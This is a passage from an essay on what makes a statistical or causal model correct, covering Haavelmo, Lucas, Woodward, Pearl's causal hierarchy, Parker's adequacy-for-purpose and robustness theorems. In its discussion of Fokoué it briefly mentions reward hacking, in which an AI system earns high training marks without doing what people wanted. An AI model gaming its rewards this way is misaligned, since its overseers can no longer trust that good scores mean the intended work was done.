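She therefore proposes that C causes E if and only if C makes E more likely in every group of cases that are alike in all the other causes of E, except those that C itself brings about. Because this condition itself mentions causes, it does not define causes in terms of associations, and she does not claim that it does. She thinks two worlds could share all their laws of association and still differ in what causes what.

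Her argument is very strong for anyone who has to choose an action. It is weaker for the insurer, who only wants to predict how long existing policyholders will live and can use the association for that without treating it as advice.

### Relations that fail when something else changes

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described a related weakness in accurate rules. Someone could drive a car along a flat, dry road and measure its top speed at each position of the throttle. The resulting relation would be very accurate, and good enough for holding the car at a chosen speed. But it would not explain how the car works, and it could fail on a hill or as soon as any part of the engine changed. Haavelmo used the word *autonomy*, borrowed from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, for a relation's ability to hold when other parts of the system change. The throttle relation has very little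 autonomy compared with the laws of friction and thermodynamics.

The throttle relation is more than a correlation, though, because pressing the pedal makes the car go faster. The causal view therefore requires a rule to hold both when someone sets its inputs and when someone changes other parts of the system. The throttle relation meets the first requirement on that road and with that engine, but it doesn't meet the second.

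Haavelmo also showed how a relation can fit past data perfectly and be useless for policy. He used the demand for a commodity, and a simplified version goes as follows. Let p be the price, R people's income, and the amount they buy

x = 20 − 2p + R.

Suppose income moved with the price throughout the recorded period, so that R = 3p. Substituting gives x = 20 + p. This shorter rule fits every past observation exactly and needs only one input, but it makes people seem to buy more as the price rises. If a government now raises the price by 1 and leaves incomes alone, they will buy 2 less. Haavelmo called a relation like x = 20 + p *confluent*, because it results from combining several others and fails when any of them changes. He thought no purely logical test could separate the original equations from the ones derived from them, so an economist has to know something about how buyers behave.

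Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this concern into an attack on the way governments used economic models. Economists call his argument the *Lucas critique*. Its best-known target was the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data that seemed to offer governments lower unemployment and higher output in return for more inflation. In Lucas's model, output rises above its trend only when prices rise faster than producers expected, because each producer mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the relative price of its own goods. Say that each percentage point of unexpected inflation adds half a point to output:

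output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation has varied around 2% for years, producers expect 2%, and the data follow the line 0.5 × inflation − 1, which gives output as a percentage above trend. The line correctly predicts output 1% above trend for a single surprising year of 4% inflation. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, producers come to expect 4%, the extra output disappears, and the line becomes 0.5 × inflation − 2. A test on held-out years would have confirmed the old line, because producers expected 2% in all of them. If inflation also becomes more erratic, producers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, and the slope falls below 0.5.

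Lucas praised the models' forecasting record and explained it partly by the forecasters' habit of adjusting an equation whenever its recent errors all ran in one direction. But he argued that the features that make short-term forecasts succeed are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". He wanted economists to estimate how people's decisions depend on the government's policy rule, which he thought possible only if people know and understand the rule. His followers tried to build models from "deep parameters", such as people's tastes and the available technology, that they expected policy not to change. That expectation is only a hypothesis, and the blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) disputes that these models escape the problem.

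### Explanation as what survives intervention

The philosopher James Woodward developed this idea into a general account of explanation. Woodward (1997) argues that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, using relations that would hold if someone intervened and that stay the same as various other things change. Such relations let us answer what Hitchcock and Woodward call "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". On their account, an ideal intervention affects the outcome only through the variable it sets. If TIAA gave each new policyholder free medical care, for example, longer lives among them would not show that the policy itself had lengthened their lives.

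Woodward (2000) also rejects the older idea that explanations need universal laws. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time and place. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too great. This relation is not a universal law, but it explains why a heavier weight stretched the spring further.

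Critics call accounts that explain causation in terms of interventions circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this charge at length. It would be a serious objection to a theory that tried to define causes without using the notion of a cause. It is less serious for the view that a correct model captures causes, since someone can use one piece of causal knowledge, such as that a coin toss decided who took a drug, to establish another.

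### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, *association*, is about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second, *intervention*, is about what would happen if someone did something. The third, *counterfactuals*, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

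*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented drug to show how far the answers can differ. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which nearly all resistant patients have and no other patients do.

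- Association: 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.
- Intervention: if everyone had to take the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody could, 40% would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have survived with it.

A model that predicts survival from drug use would correctly predict that people who take the drug do better. A health official who therefore gave the drug to everyone would cut survival from 44%, the rate under the doctors' own prescribing, to 25%. No experiment could check the counterfactual figure directly, because nobody can go back and treat patients who have died.

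Data of the first kind can't answer questions of the second, however much of it there is. Bareinboim and colleagues show why with two small models. In both, two fair coins stand for everything unobserved about a patient. In model A, the patient gets a treatment if the first coin is heads and recovers if the second coin is heads. In model B, the patient gets the treatment if the coins match and recovers if the first coin is heads. A patient in model B whose first coin is tails and second is heads also recovers if treated. This last rule normally has no effect, because those coins don't match and the patient goes untreated.

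| Coins | A: treated? | A: recovers? | A: recovers if everyone is treated? | B: treated? | B: recovers? | B: recovers if everyone is treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| heads, tails | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| tails, heads | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| tails, tails | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

In each model, a quarter of patients are treated and recover, a quarter are treated and don't recover, a quarter are untreated and recover, and a quarter are untreated and don't recover. Even a billion patient records would not be enough to tell the models apart, and any rule that predicts recovery from treatment has the same accuracy in both. Yet if everyone were treated, half the patients would recover in model A and three quarters in model B.

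Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data at one level of the causal hierarchy almost never determine the answers at the next, a result they call the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For every structural causal model, there is another with the same observed distribution but different effects of interventions. The effects of interventions also do not determine counterfactuals, except in models so rare that one drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being among them. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived without the treatment in the second.

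In-distribution accuracy measures how well a model captures associations, so no test score alone can show that the model gives right answers about interventions. The survey *Causal Inference* (2025) likewise starts from the point that conclusions about interventions require assumptions that a study of associations does not.

The theorem still allows us to learn about causes from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations combined with fairly modest assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables may affect which, often answer questions about interventions. Even without such a diagram, observations narrow the answer. In the coin example, half of the patients are treated and half of those recover, which is 25% of all patients. If everyone were treated, anywhere from none to all of the other half might recover, so the overall recovery rate must lie between 25% and 75%.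 Model B reaches the upper limit.

Nor does it follow that every model ought to answer second-level questions. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to that conclusion. He calls AI systems without causal grounding "sophisticated correlation machines". He traces three of their faults to "causal blindness": false statements by language models, failures under distribution shift, and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high marks in training without doing what people wanted. He also offers a theorem that any rule relying on "spurious" features must do badly in some environment. But his proof assumes that a feature whose relation to the target never changes must be causal, and the eye colours of siblings are a counterexample. (Other theorems link invariance to good worst-case performance under more careful conditions.)

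Fokoué also holds that systems trained only on observations, which he says include nearly all current language models, are provably confined to the first level. But Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at the second level. Text written by people also includes reports of experiments, so a system trained only on text can still learn answers to questions about interventions, as a student does from a textbook.

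### Which variables, and in how much detail?

Causal claims depend on how someone divides the world into variables. Doctors long believed that one kind of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. If they were right, raising total cholesterol would have no single effect on that risk, because the effect would depend on which kind went up. A model with total cholesterol as an input might predict heart disease well even though total cholesterol would have no definite effect for the model to capture.

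Lucas found the same problem with a tax credit for investment. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to last. But firms that expect it to end soon hurry to invest while they can. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes, lasting one year on average with gaps of five, could stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent one. Introducing a temporary credit and introducing a permanent one are therefore different interventions, and a model without a variable for firms' expectations cannot distinguish them.

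One reply is that this makes causal claims incomplete rather than subjective. The choice of variables determines which question a person asks, but once they specify which cholesterol rises, or what firms have been told, what would happen is a matter of fact. This seems right, but it means nobody can call a model causally correct without first naming the variables and the changes that matter.

A harder problem is that causes can be described at different levels of detail. A driver would say the pedal causes the car's speed, a mechanic would refer to fuel and air in the engine, and a physicist would refer to heat and pressure. Haavelmo accepted that any set of relations might follow from a more basic set with still more autonomy. If only the most basic description counted as correct, almost no model in medicine or economics would qualify.

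Invariance comes in degrees, so a model can be more or less correct depending on how many changes its relations survive, and it need not describe the most fundamental level. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a woman with genes for dark skin who never learns to read because people in her racist society deny her an education over her skin colour. An intervention on her genes would have changed whether she could read, so by the interventionist test her genes are a cause of her illiteracy. But the relation would vanish in a society without that prejudice. Someone who treats invariance as a matter of degree can grant that the relation is causal but has very little invariance, and can therefore object to a model that presents it as a fact about genes.

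Ranking relations in this way requires deciding which changes count and how much. Haavelmo defined autonomy using a measure of the "size" or "importance" of a class of possible changes, but he did not say how to choose the measure. He also pointed out that a relation with little autonomy may last a long time if the changes that would break it never happen. Steinhardt's proposal also leaves the measure unspecified. The causal view partly specifies it, because the changes that count must include interventions on the model's own inputs.

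### Models that leave things out

Every practical causal model omits something. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves say that working out a full set of causal equations is "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. If a correct model had to capture all the causes, hardly any models would be correct.

Haavelmo partly answered this by distinguishing a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, and factual influence is how much of the variation in a given set of data comes from the factor. Many things could affect how much people buy, but most hardly vary or hardly matter in a given period. A model can leave those out and still describe the period well, but it becomes unreliable if one of them starts to vary.

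In later work, Cartwright doubted that causal models are much use for judging policies, because a policy may change many things in the system besides its target, including some that nobody foresaw. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, replies that the mistake is in the question, not the model. If a government raises X by a method that also affects other variables, the analyst should ask for the effect of that method, including its side effects, rather than the effect of do(X). Pearl reads Lucas in the same way, as telling economists to specify the model correctly and use it to answer the right question.

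Pearl is right about the logic, but Cartwright's difficulty remains, because someone still has to know the side effects to include them in the model, and nobody can include the unforeseen ones. More usefully, he suggests that even a wrong model can help if each conclusion comes with the assumptions it depends on, so that people can judge whether those assumptions hold. By that standard, an incomplete model can be correct about one intervention and uninformative about another. A randomized drug trial is an extreme case, since it can establish how the drug affects survival in the people studied without providing any information about how the drug works.

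### Predicting a disease from its symptoms

Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects, and this is accepted practice. In the example of C, Y and S, the rule that used the symptom had a fifth of the error of the rule that used only the cause. Bareinboim and colleagues give "What does a symptom tell us about the disease?" as their standard example of a first-level question. By their classification, a model can diagnose a disease without any information about interventions.

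People who hold the causal view have a good reply, but it shifts their judgment from the rule to the equations behind it. Someone who knows the equations Y = C + U and S = Y + V, and the sizes of the noise terms U and V, can derive the rule 0.2C + 0.8S. They can also work out that the rule will fail if the thermometer breaks, and that C alone is then the best guide. Someone who got the rule by fitting data has the same formula and makes the same predictions, but has no way to know when to abandon it. People who hold the causal view can therefore accept predictions from symptoms, but they require a set of equations that yields both the prediction and the conditions under which it fails.

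This demand is more plausible than requiring every input to be a cause. It also means that nobody can tell whether a prediction rule is correct by examining the rule alone. And it requires giving up the more accurate rule when nobody knows the equations.

### Tasks with no causal process

Some targets have no causes. Nothing causes 127 to be prime in the way that a germ causes an illness, and nobody can intervene to make it composite. If correctness always meant capturing causes, no program that recognises primes could be correct, even one that applies the definition perfectly.

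Yet such programs can have a fault much like a shortcut. Suppose a model trained on the whole numbers from 11 to 120 learns to call a number prime if it is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Every composite number in that range is divisible by at least one of them, so held-out testing in the range would find no errors. The rule fails at 121, which is 11 × 11, and it wrongly calls 63 of the numbers from 121 to 1,000 prime. A critic would want to describe this model in the same terms as the one that detected pneumonia from a metal marker, but can't say that it missed the cause.

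The simplest reply is to restrict the view to targets that some process produces. Philosophers treat explanation without causes as a separate subject, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves it to another entry. A more ambitious reply keeps Woodward's question about what would be different if things had been different, but drops the requirement that someone could bring the difference about. Whether a number is prime, for example, depends on whether any smaller number above 1 divides it, not just on whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 does. On this broader version, a correct rule has to capture what its target depends on, which means causes for disease or inflation and a definition for primes.

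## The view that correct means fit for a given decision

People who hold the decision-relative view think that calling a model correct means little unless you say who is using it and what for. They see no conflict in an insurer treating a TIAA policy as a sign of long life even though buying one would not help a teacher live longer. Economists worked out much of this view in the 1940s, when some of them hoped to help governments plan, and philosophers of science later gave it exact definitions.

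### Forecasters and planners

In 1941 the economist Jakob Marschak asked the Rockefeller Foundation for money so that Haavelmo could join his research project. As Bjerkholt recounts in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference* (2010), Marschak described Haavelmo as one of very few people who could tell two kinds of problem apart: "meteorological" problems, in which economists predict events that nobody controls, and "engineering" problems, in which they estimate what a given government policy would do. Marschak warned that the two often require quite different numbers.

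Haavelmo wrote of astronomers and planners instead, in a 1943 article that shows where the difference comes from. In a simplified version of his example, people spend 60% of any extra income, with some random variation x:

consumption = 0.6 × income + constant + x

income = consumption + investment

Suppose investment varies at random, independently of x and with the same variance. In the records, consumption is then higher by 0.8, not 0.6, for each extra unit of income. When people happen to spend more, their spending becomes other people's income, so high income is partly a result of high consumption. A forecaster estimating consumption from income should use 0.8, which gives half the mean squared error of 0.6. But suppose the government adjusts public spending to hold income at a chosen level. Extra consumption can no longer push income up, and raising the chosen level by 1 raises consumption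 by only 0.6, so a planner who used 0.8 would overestimate the increase.

Marschak wrote to Haavelmo in May 1943 to check his understanding that fitting a line directly to the data was good enough for "predictions", but that "policies" required estimates of the theoretical equations. Haavelmo agreed, with reservations. He saw a possible use for the causal equations even in forecasting. In one of his examples, four forecasting coefficients depended on only three unknown quantities, and fitting the forecasting equations separately would ignore that restriction. He was not yet sure which method gave better estimates.

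### The taxed firm

Marschak argued in "Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction" (1953) that knowledge is useful if it helps somebody choose the best action, so which knowledge is worth having depends on the decision. His example was a firm with no competitors that pays a tax on each unit it sells.

With simple numbers, suppose that buyers will pay a price of 20 − q if the firm offers q units. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the tax is 4. The firm keeps 20 − q − 2 − 4 on each unit, so

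profit = (14 − q) × q = 14q − q².

If the tax stays at 4, the manager needs only this curve. She can find it by trying different outputs and recording the profit. The curve shows that the best output is 7, which earns 49. She doesn't have to know why the first coefficient is 14.

Now the government announces a tax of 8. The old curve still peaks at an output of 7, which would earn only 21 under the new tax, while an output of 5 would earn 25. The manager can work this out in advance if she also knows that the new tax takes another 4 from every unit, because she can then subtract 4q from the old curve. She still doesn't need to know demand and costs separately.

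The tax office has a different decision to make. To raise as much revenue as possible, it must know how the firm will respond to taxes that nobody has tried. A firm that maximises its profit will sell (18 − t)/2 units at a tax of t, where 18 is the 20 in the demand equation minus the unit cost of 2. Revenue is therefore t(18 − t)/2, which is highest at a tax of 9. If the tax had often changed in the past, the office could skip the theory and fit revenue directly to the tax rate, but it couldn't do this if the tax had always been 4, because the data would contain no variation in the tax.

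Marschak's example does not include a price cap, but setting one would require still more knowledge. With the tax at 4 and a cap of 10, the firm would earn 4 on each unit and sell the 10 units that buyers want. Now suppose that buyers would pay 25 − q and that each unit cost 7 to make. The profit curve would be the same, and so would the firm's response to any tax, because 25 − 7 is also 18. With the same tax and cap, however, this firm would lose 1 on every unit and stop producing. An official therefore has to know demand and costs separately to set a cap, but not to set a tax.

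James Heckman and his colleagues later named the principle *Marschak's Maxim*. As Weyl summarises it, economists should choose the estimation method that can answer their question with the fewest assumptions. Heckman (1999) writes in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that one of the field's main achievements is its account of how causal quantities help to forecast the effects of policies "never previously experienced". If the tax has always been 4, the tax office is forecasting the effects of such a policy.

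### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) gives the view its most exact form in *Model Evaluation*. She objects to the common idea that a good fit with observations confirms a model. Scientists usually know from the start that some of a model's assumptions are false, so they have little reason to test whether the whole model is true. Someone who thinks the data have confirmed a model may also trust other results from it that they shouldn't. Parker would rather test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as predicting, explaining or teaching something.

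Parker defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate for a purpose in *one instance of use* if and only if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a purpose in a *type of use* if and only if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. To specify a type of use, one must state the users, their method and the circumstances. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use a model to predict whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels at certain places within 48 hours, following their usual procedure in a climate like today's and without power cuts. How likely success has to be depends partly on how much the purpose matters.

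*Fitness* for a purpose comes in degrees, because some purposes can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent. Parker's example is improving Illinois high school students' knowledge of geography. An evaluator ranks possible achievements from the smallest acceptable improvement to the largest anyone wants. The higher the achievement a model is adequate for, the fitter it is. A globe that almost always raises test scores by at least 10 points when used in class is fitter than one that almost always raises them by at least 5 but seldom by 10.

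Parker infers that a model must jointly suit its target, its user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. A very accurate set of equations may be too complex for the user to find the explanation in it. A simplification in a forecasting model may amplify errors common in the starting data, though the model might forecast well with a different way of estimating the starting conditions. So how a model ought to represent its target can depend on who will use it and how.

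Suppose the purpose is to estimate the severity of an infection with a mean squared error of at most 0.5. By her definitions, the rule that uses only the cause is never adequate, because its error is 1. The rule that also uses the fever reading is adequate as long as broken thermometers produce no more than about 10% of the readings. Between 10% and 28%, it is still more accurate than the causal rule, but neither is adequate.

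Testing for adequacy also differs from testing how accurately a model represents its target. A large error in one part of a model may not matter if another part reliably cancels it. Evaluators can sometimes test adequacy directly by trying the model in a sample of the relevant uses, but often they can't. Parker describes a model that researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100 under several possible climates, at most one of which will occur. The researchers compared its results with past observations and asked experts and local people whether its responses to changes in the dikes looked plausible. They also needed it to run fast enough to compare many policies. They judged it adequate but, as Parker points out, did not explain why passing these checks was enough. Experts' judgments of plausibility are fairly weak evidence of how the model would perform in a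 climate none of them has seen.

### Purposes that require the right reasons

Parker remarks that a goal can include limits on how someone reaches it. A scientist may want to predict whether something will happen, and to do so "for roughly the right reasons", by taking account of the main factors that determine it. A pneumonia detector that relies on the metal marker might be adequate for prediction alone at one hospital but inadequate for this stricter goal on the same scans.

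This lets people who hold the causal view restate their demand as a purpose. Parker makes a similar concession in response to the objection that her view is too narrow for pure science, where people sometimes want an accurate representation for its own sake. She says that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. Both moves make her view hard to refute, but they also mean that it resolves fewer disagreements. The predictive and causal views then describe two purposes among many, and people still disagree about which purpose they should have.

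Some decisions require causal knowledge even if the stated goal doesn't mention it. Haavelmo's planner may not care about explanation, but she will still get the wrong answer if she uses 0.8. Needing causal knowledge to make the decision is a better reason to demand it than a preference for models that are right for the right reasons. This reason applies to fewer cases, though, since the forecaster doesn't need causal knowledge.

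### Getting only the necessary facts right

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, reply to van Fraassen that people accept theories for particular purposes, very few of which require empirical adequacy. Someone who wants to cut bread has no reason to pay extra for a Swiss Army knife that cuts it worse. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright would ask only that a theory be right enough about the facts that matter for its purpose, and they admit that this criterion is trivial.

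Some models of the business cycle treat all consumers as identical, and so predict that the volume of trade will be zero. That prediction is wildly wrong, but the error may not matter to an economist who wants to know how total consumption moves. For forecasting in areas where causes change often and unpredictably, the econometrician David Hendry recommends models that forecasters know to be false over attempts to model the true causes, because the false models catch up quickly after a change. His advice is awkward for the causal view, because people usually cite changing conditions as a reason to prefer causal models.

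Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright can think of one reason to want a theory that is right about everything observable. Its users would never have to consider which predictions to trust. They compare such a user to a shopper who drives hundreds of miles to a store that sells everything, rather than learn which local shops are good. They think it cheaper and safer to rely on a theory where it has a good record, build prototypes, leave a margin for error and keep checking. That is sensible advice for an engineer who can test a prototype, but it helps much less when a failure would take decades to appear, as it might with the dikes.

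### Pragmatism about causal models

Judging models by their purpose can also support more causal modelling. In *Position*, the statistician Joshua Loftus (2024) argues that researchers hold causal models to a higher standard than predictive ones. Causal models make additional assumptions, so reviewers have more to criticise. Loftus would ask of both kinds of model whether they are "useful for a certain purpose". Classical mechanics is false, but an engineer can safely use it to control a car. Likewise, an imperfect causal diagram may be good enough for choosing what to do next, even if nobody should treat it as a settled conclusion.

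Loftus also argues that people usually want causal conclusions, whatever their models can support. One of the reviews he cites, by Haber and colleagues (2022), covered 1,170 health articles that did not report randomized trials. The researchers rarely declared an interest in causal effects, but they recommended some action in about 60% of the discussion sections. This is a problem for judging a model by its stated purpose, because the researchers' real purpose may be different. Loftus suspects, though he says he has no evidence, that a preference for predictive models is often a way of avoiding responsibility. An author can write that one thing "is linked to" another and leave readers to draw the causal conclusion.

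He worries most about what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, in which people copy the look of success without understanding what produces it. Standard tasks and automated tools make this easy in machine learning, since a student can soon get an impressive score without knowing where the method fails. A pragmatist who accepted that score as proof that the model is useful would be making the same mistake.

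In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) carry pragmatism further by calling causality itself "operational, contextual, and subjective". A physicist could explain a broken vase by how cracks spread among its molecules. Its owners would say that the cat knocked it off the shelf, which is more useful to them because they can do something about the cat. Lange and Kording conclude that a causal model is a tool a limited agent uses to choose actions. In complex settings, they argue, researchers should worry less about mathematical guarantees and more about whether a model is good enough to act on.

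The vase example shows that a person's goals affect which causes are worth mentioning. It doesn't show that causes are subjective, because whether shutting the cat out would have saved the vase doesn't depend on anyone's goals.

### When the purpose or the user changes

A judgement that a model is adequate can become outdated even though the model hasn't changed. The manager's profit curve stopped being adequate when the tax rose from 4 to 8, although her goal stayed the same. The tax office couldn't use her curve without adding a theory of how she chooses output. If she had recorded demand and costs separately, she and the tax office could have used the same model, and so could an official who wanted to set a price cap.

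This is a serious difficulty when the people who make something are not the people who use it. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the view from models to data, arguing that people should judge data, too, by its fitness for particular purposes. They also discuss how scientists reuse old data for new purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replies that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when different people generate and use the data. Wallis analyses a case from research on microbiomes, which are communities of microbes such as those in the gut.

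A defender of this view can say that each new user should evaluate the data or model again. That follows from the definitions, but it leaves the work to people who may not know how the makers processed the data or what they discarded. A maker could instead aim to serve many users whose decisions nobody can foresee. It would then be more reasonable for her to want a model that is accurate about many things and holds under many changes, which is much of what the other two views demand.

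Critics worry that Parker's view makes a model's speed or ease of use seem as important as how well it represents its target. Parker agrees that faithful models are desirable for many scientific purposes, but argues that they are not always the best tool, because users have limited time and understanding. An unfaithful model may do one job better than a faithful one but be useless for another.

### Lucky models and false ones

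If "correct" just means "useful", a lucky model counts as correct. Parker accepts something close to this for single instances. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to conclude that human emissions caused most of the warming since 1950, and she is right. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. A model that is adequate for a type of use is rarely just lucky, because if it almost always succeeds across a wide range of uses, its features probably explain why. The football rule was adequate for each of 16 elections but not for presidential elections in general.

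False models pass both tests. Ptolemy's astronomy was adequate for navigation, and astronomers were still right to call it false. Anyone who says it was correct for navigators has to explain what "correct" adds to "useful". Parker doesn't face this problem, because she defines only adequacy, not truth. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright similarly write about which theories to accept. None of them claims that correctness is just adequacy, which is the weakest version of the view. Their own version is a good way to decide whether to use a model, which is often the question that matters.

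Adequacy is relative to a purpose but not to anyone's opinion, so the objection that this view makes correctness relative is less damaging than it sounds. With the tax at 8, the manager will choose the wrong output if she relies on her old curve, even if everyone in the firm believes in it. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright insist on getting the necessary facts right, including facts about things nobody can see, such as the microbes that cause a stomach ache.

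Showing that a model is adequate for a purpose doesn't show that the purpose is good. A misleading sales forecast might be adequate for winning an investor's money. A critic has to either object to that purpose or judge the forecast by the investor's purpose, for which it is inadequate.

### Who decides which circumstances count

Someone has to set the boundaries of a type of use, and if they are narrow enough, almost any model is adequate. Russell's chicken expected to be fed every day, which was an excellent rule for any period that excludes the day it was killed. Parker's hurricane forecasters work "in a climate like today's", and as the climate warms, someone will have to decide when that description no longer applies.

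People can at least specify the circumstances in which the model must work before they test it, and try to cover the cases its users will meet. This prevents anyone from redefining those circumstances afterwards to exclude the failures, but next year's cases may still fall outside them.

Evaluators may therefore often be unable to say whether a model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised this difficulty for climate models and proposed judging them by whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out. Parker answers that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve than accurate prediction. She suggests that when evaluators cannot show a model is adequate for one purpose, they can look for a related, less demanding purpose that still interests them. Whether this helps depends on the decision. An official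 deciding which floods to rehearse for can use a list of possible ones, but an official who has to find the cheapest dike that will fail no more than once in a thousand years needs probabilities.

Parker also considers the complaint that her view blames models for their users' failures. An excellent model may fail because its user misunderstands it or feeds it poor data. She replies that the model is then inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be to change something other than the model. For example, the forecasters could keep their model and improve their starting data.

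## What theorems say about changed conditions

Whether a rule must be causal to stay accurate when conditions change is partly a mathematical question. The answer depends on which changes can happen and on whether the user cares about the worst case or the average.

### The worst case

Take any rule aC + bS for predicting Y in the example of the cause, the target and the symptom. Suppose someone can set C to any value c and S to any value s, while Y = C + U still holds. The gap between Y and the prediction is c + U − ac − bs, so the mean squared error is

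((1 − a)c − bs)² + 1,

where the 1 comes from the noise U. If b is not zero, someone can make this error as large as they like by setting c to 0 and s to a huge number. If b is zero but a is not 1, a huge c has the same effect. Only the rule with a = 1 and b = 0, which is the causal rule, keeps its error at 1 whatever anyone does. Every other rule of this form has an unlimited worst case.

*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the general result for linear models. It covers many *environments*, which are circumstances with different distributions, such as countries or periods. Among all linear rules, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case error when the variables other than the target can change by any amount. This holds if the inputs include all the direct causes of the target, nothing changes the target except through those causes, and the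 way they produce it stays fixed. Part of this goes back to Haavelmo, who saw in 1943 that the relation between a target and its causes stays the same when only the causes change.

The causal rule also fails if the conditions do not hold. If a vaccine halves the effect of each dose of the germ, so that Y = 0.5C + U, a rule that predicts Y = C has an error of 0.25c² + 1, which also has no upper limit. The theorem also covers extreme changes. Arjovsky and colleagues include every possible experimental condition in their set of environments, including one in which we "switch off the Sun".

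The causal rule may not have the best worst case when an unrecorded variable, such as a patient's age, affects both an input and the target. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that it still does if the interventions break the link between age and the input or, in linear models, if they make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. Under weaker interventions, a non-causal rule may do better because the input carries information about age. But the strength of the hidden influence limits how far the better rule can differ from the causal one, and the non-causal rule's advantage may not last if the interventions differ from those expected.

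### Limited changes

Suppose thermometers never break completely but sometimes become less precise, adding independent noise to S with a variance of at most 0.75. At worst, S is then a reading of Y with an error variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which makes it as informative as C. The rule with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5C + 0.5S, with an error of 0.5. The original rule, 0.2C + 0.8S, has a worst-case error of 0.68, and the causal rule has an error of 1. If the extra variance could reach 8.75, the best weight on S would fall to 0.1 and the worst-case error would be 0.9, but the weight would reach zero only if the extra variance had no limit.

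*Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (Kennerberg and Wit, 2023) gives the best rule for a much more general version of this problem, in which future shifts are at most some multiple of the shifts in the training data. Somebody has to choose that multiple, because it can't be determined from the training data.

An effect of the target can also be a safe input if nobody interferes with it. In the example, the rule 0.2C + 0.8S keeps its error of 0.2 whatever happens to C, as long as the thermometers work. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) therefore states its theorem for any *invariant set* of inputs, meaning a set whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment. It proves that the best rule using only these inputs has the smallest worst-case error across all populations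 that preserve this relation. These populations always include one in which the other inputs add nothing, and no rule can beat the invariant one there.

Real interventions are more limited than this adversary's, because they act through a particular causal structure. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using every stable input is therefore not always the most robust choice. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) finds a related exception. If someone interferes with one effect of the target, variables further downstream may be only slightly affected and still carry a lot of information about the target. A rule that leaves them out can then have a larger worst-case error than one that uses them, though leaving them out is best when the interventions are strong enough.

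To stay accurate when conditions change, a model must therefore avoid inputs whose relation to the target might change badly. Using only the target's causes is one way to do this, but it can throw away a lot of useful information.

### The average case

The average error depends on how often each change happens. In the worked example, the rule that uses the symptom has a lower average error than the causal rule as long as thermometers give random readings in fewer than about 28% of cases. That threshold assumes that nobody adjusts the rule. If a developer knows that half of the thermometers will be broken, but not which ones, the best linear rule is 0.875C + 0.25S, and its average error of 0.875 is still lower than the causal rule's. The best weight on S reaches zero only if every thermometer is broken, so someone who cares about the average and knows how often thermometers break has no reason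 to use the causal rule here unless all of them are broken.

Developers rarely know how often future conditions will differ. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a case in which one input is an effect of the target, the strength of that effect varies between environments, and the developer sees only a few environments. If the strengths average zero, so that this input rises with the target in some environments and falls in others, a rule that uses only the invariant inputs does at least as well on average as one that learns from all the inputs and data pooled from all the training environments. If the average is not zero, the invariant rule is sure to do better only when the strengths vary enough. When they hardly vary, the effect predicts the target reliably, and a rule that ignores it may do worse.

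A hospital that can tolerate some bad estimates has good reason to care about a model's average error, but someone who would be ruined by a single huge error has more reason to care about the worst case. The theorems don't establish which standard is right.

### Looking for invariance in data

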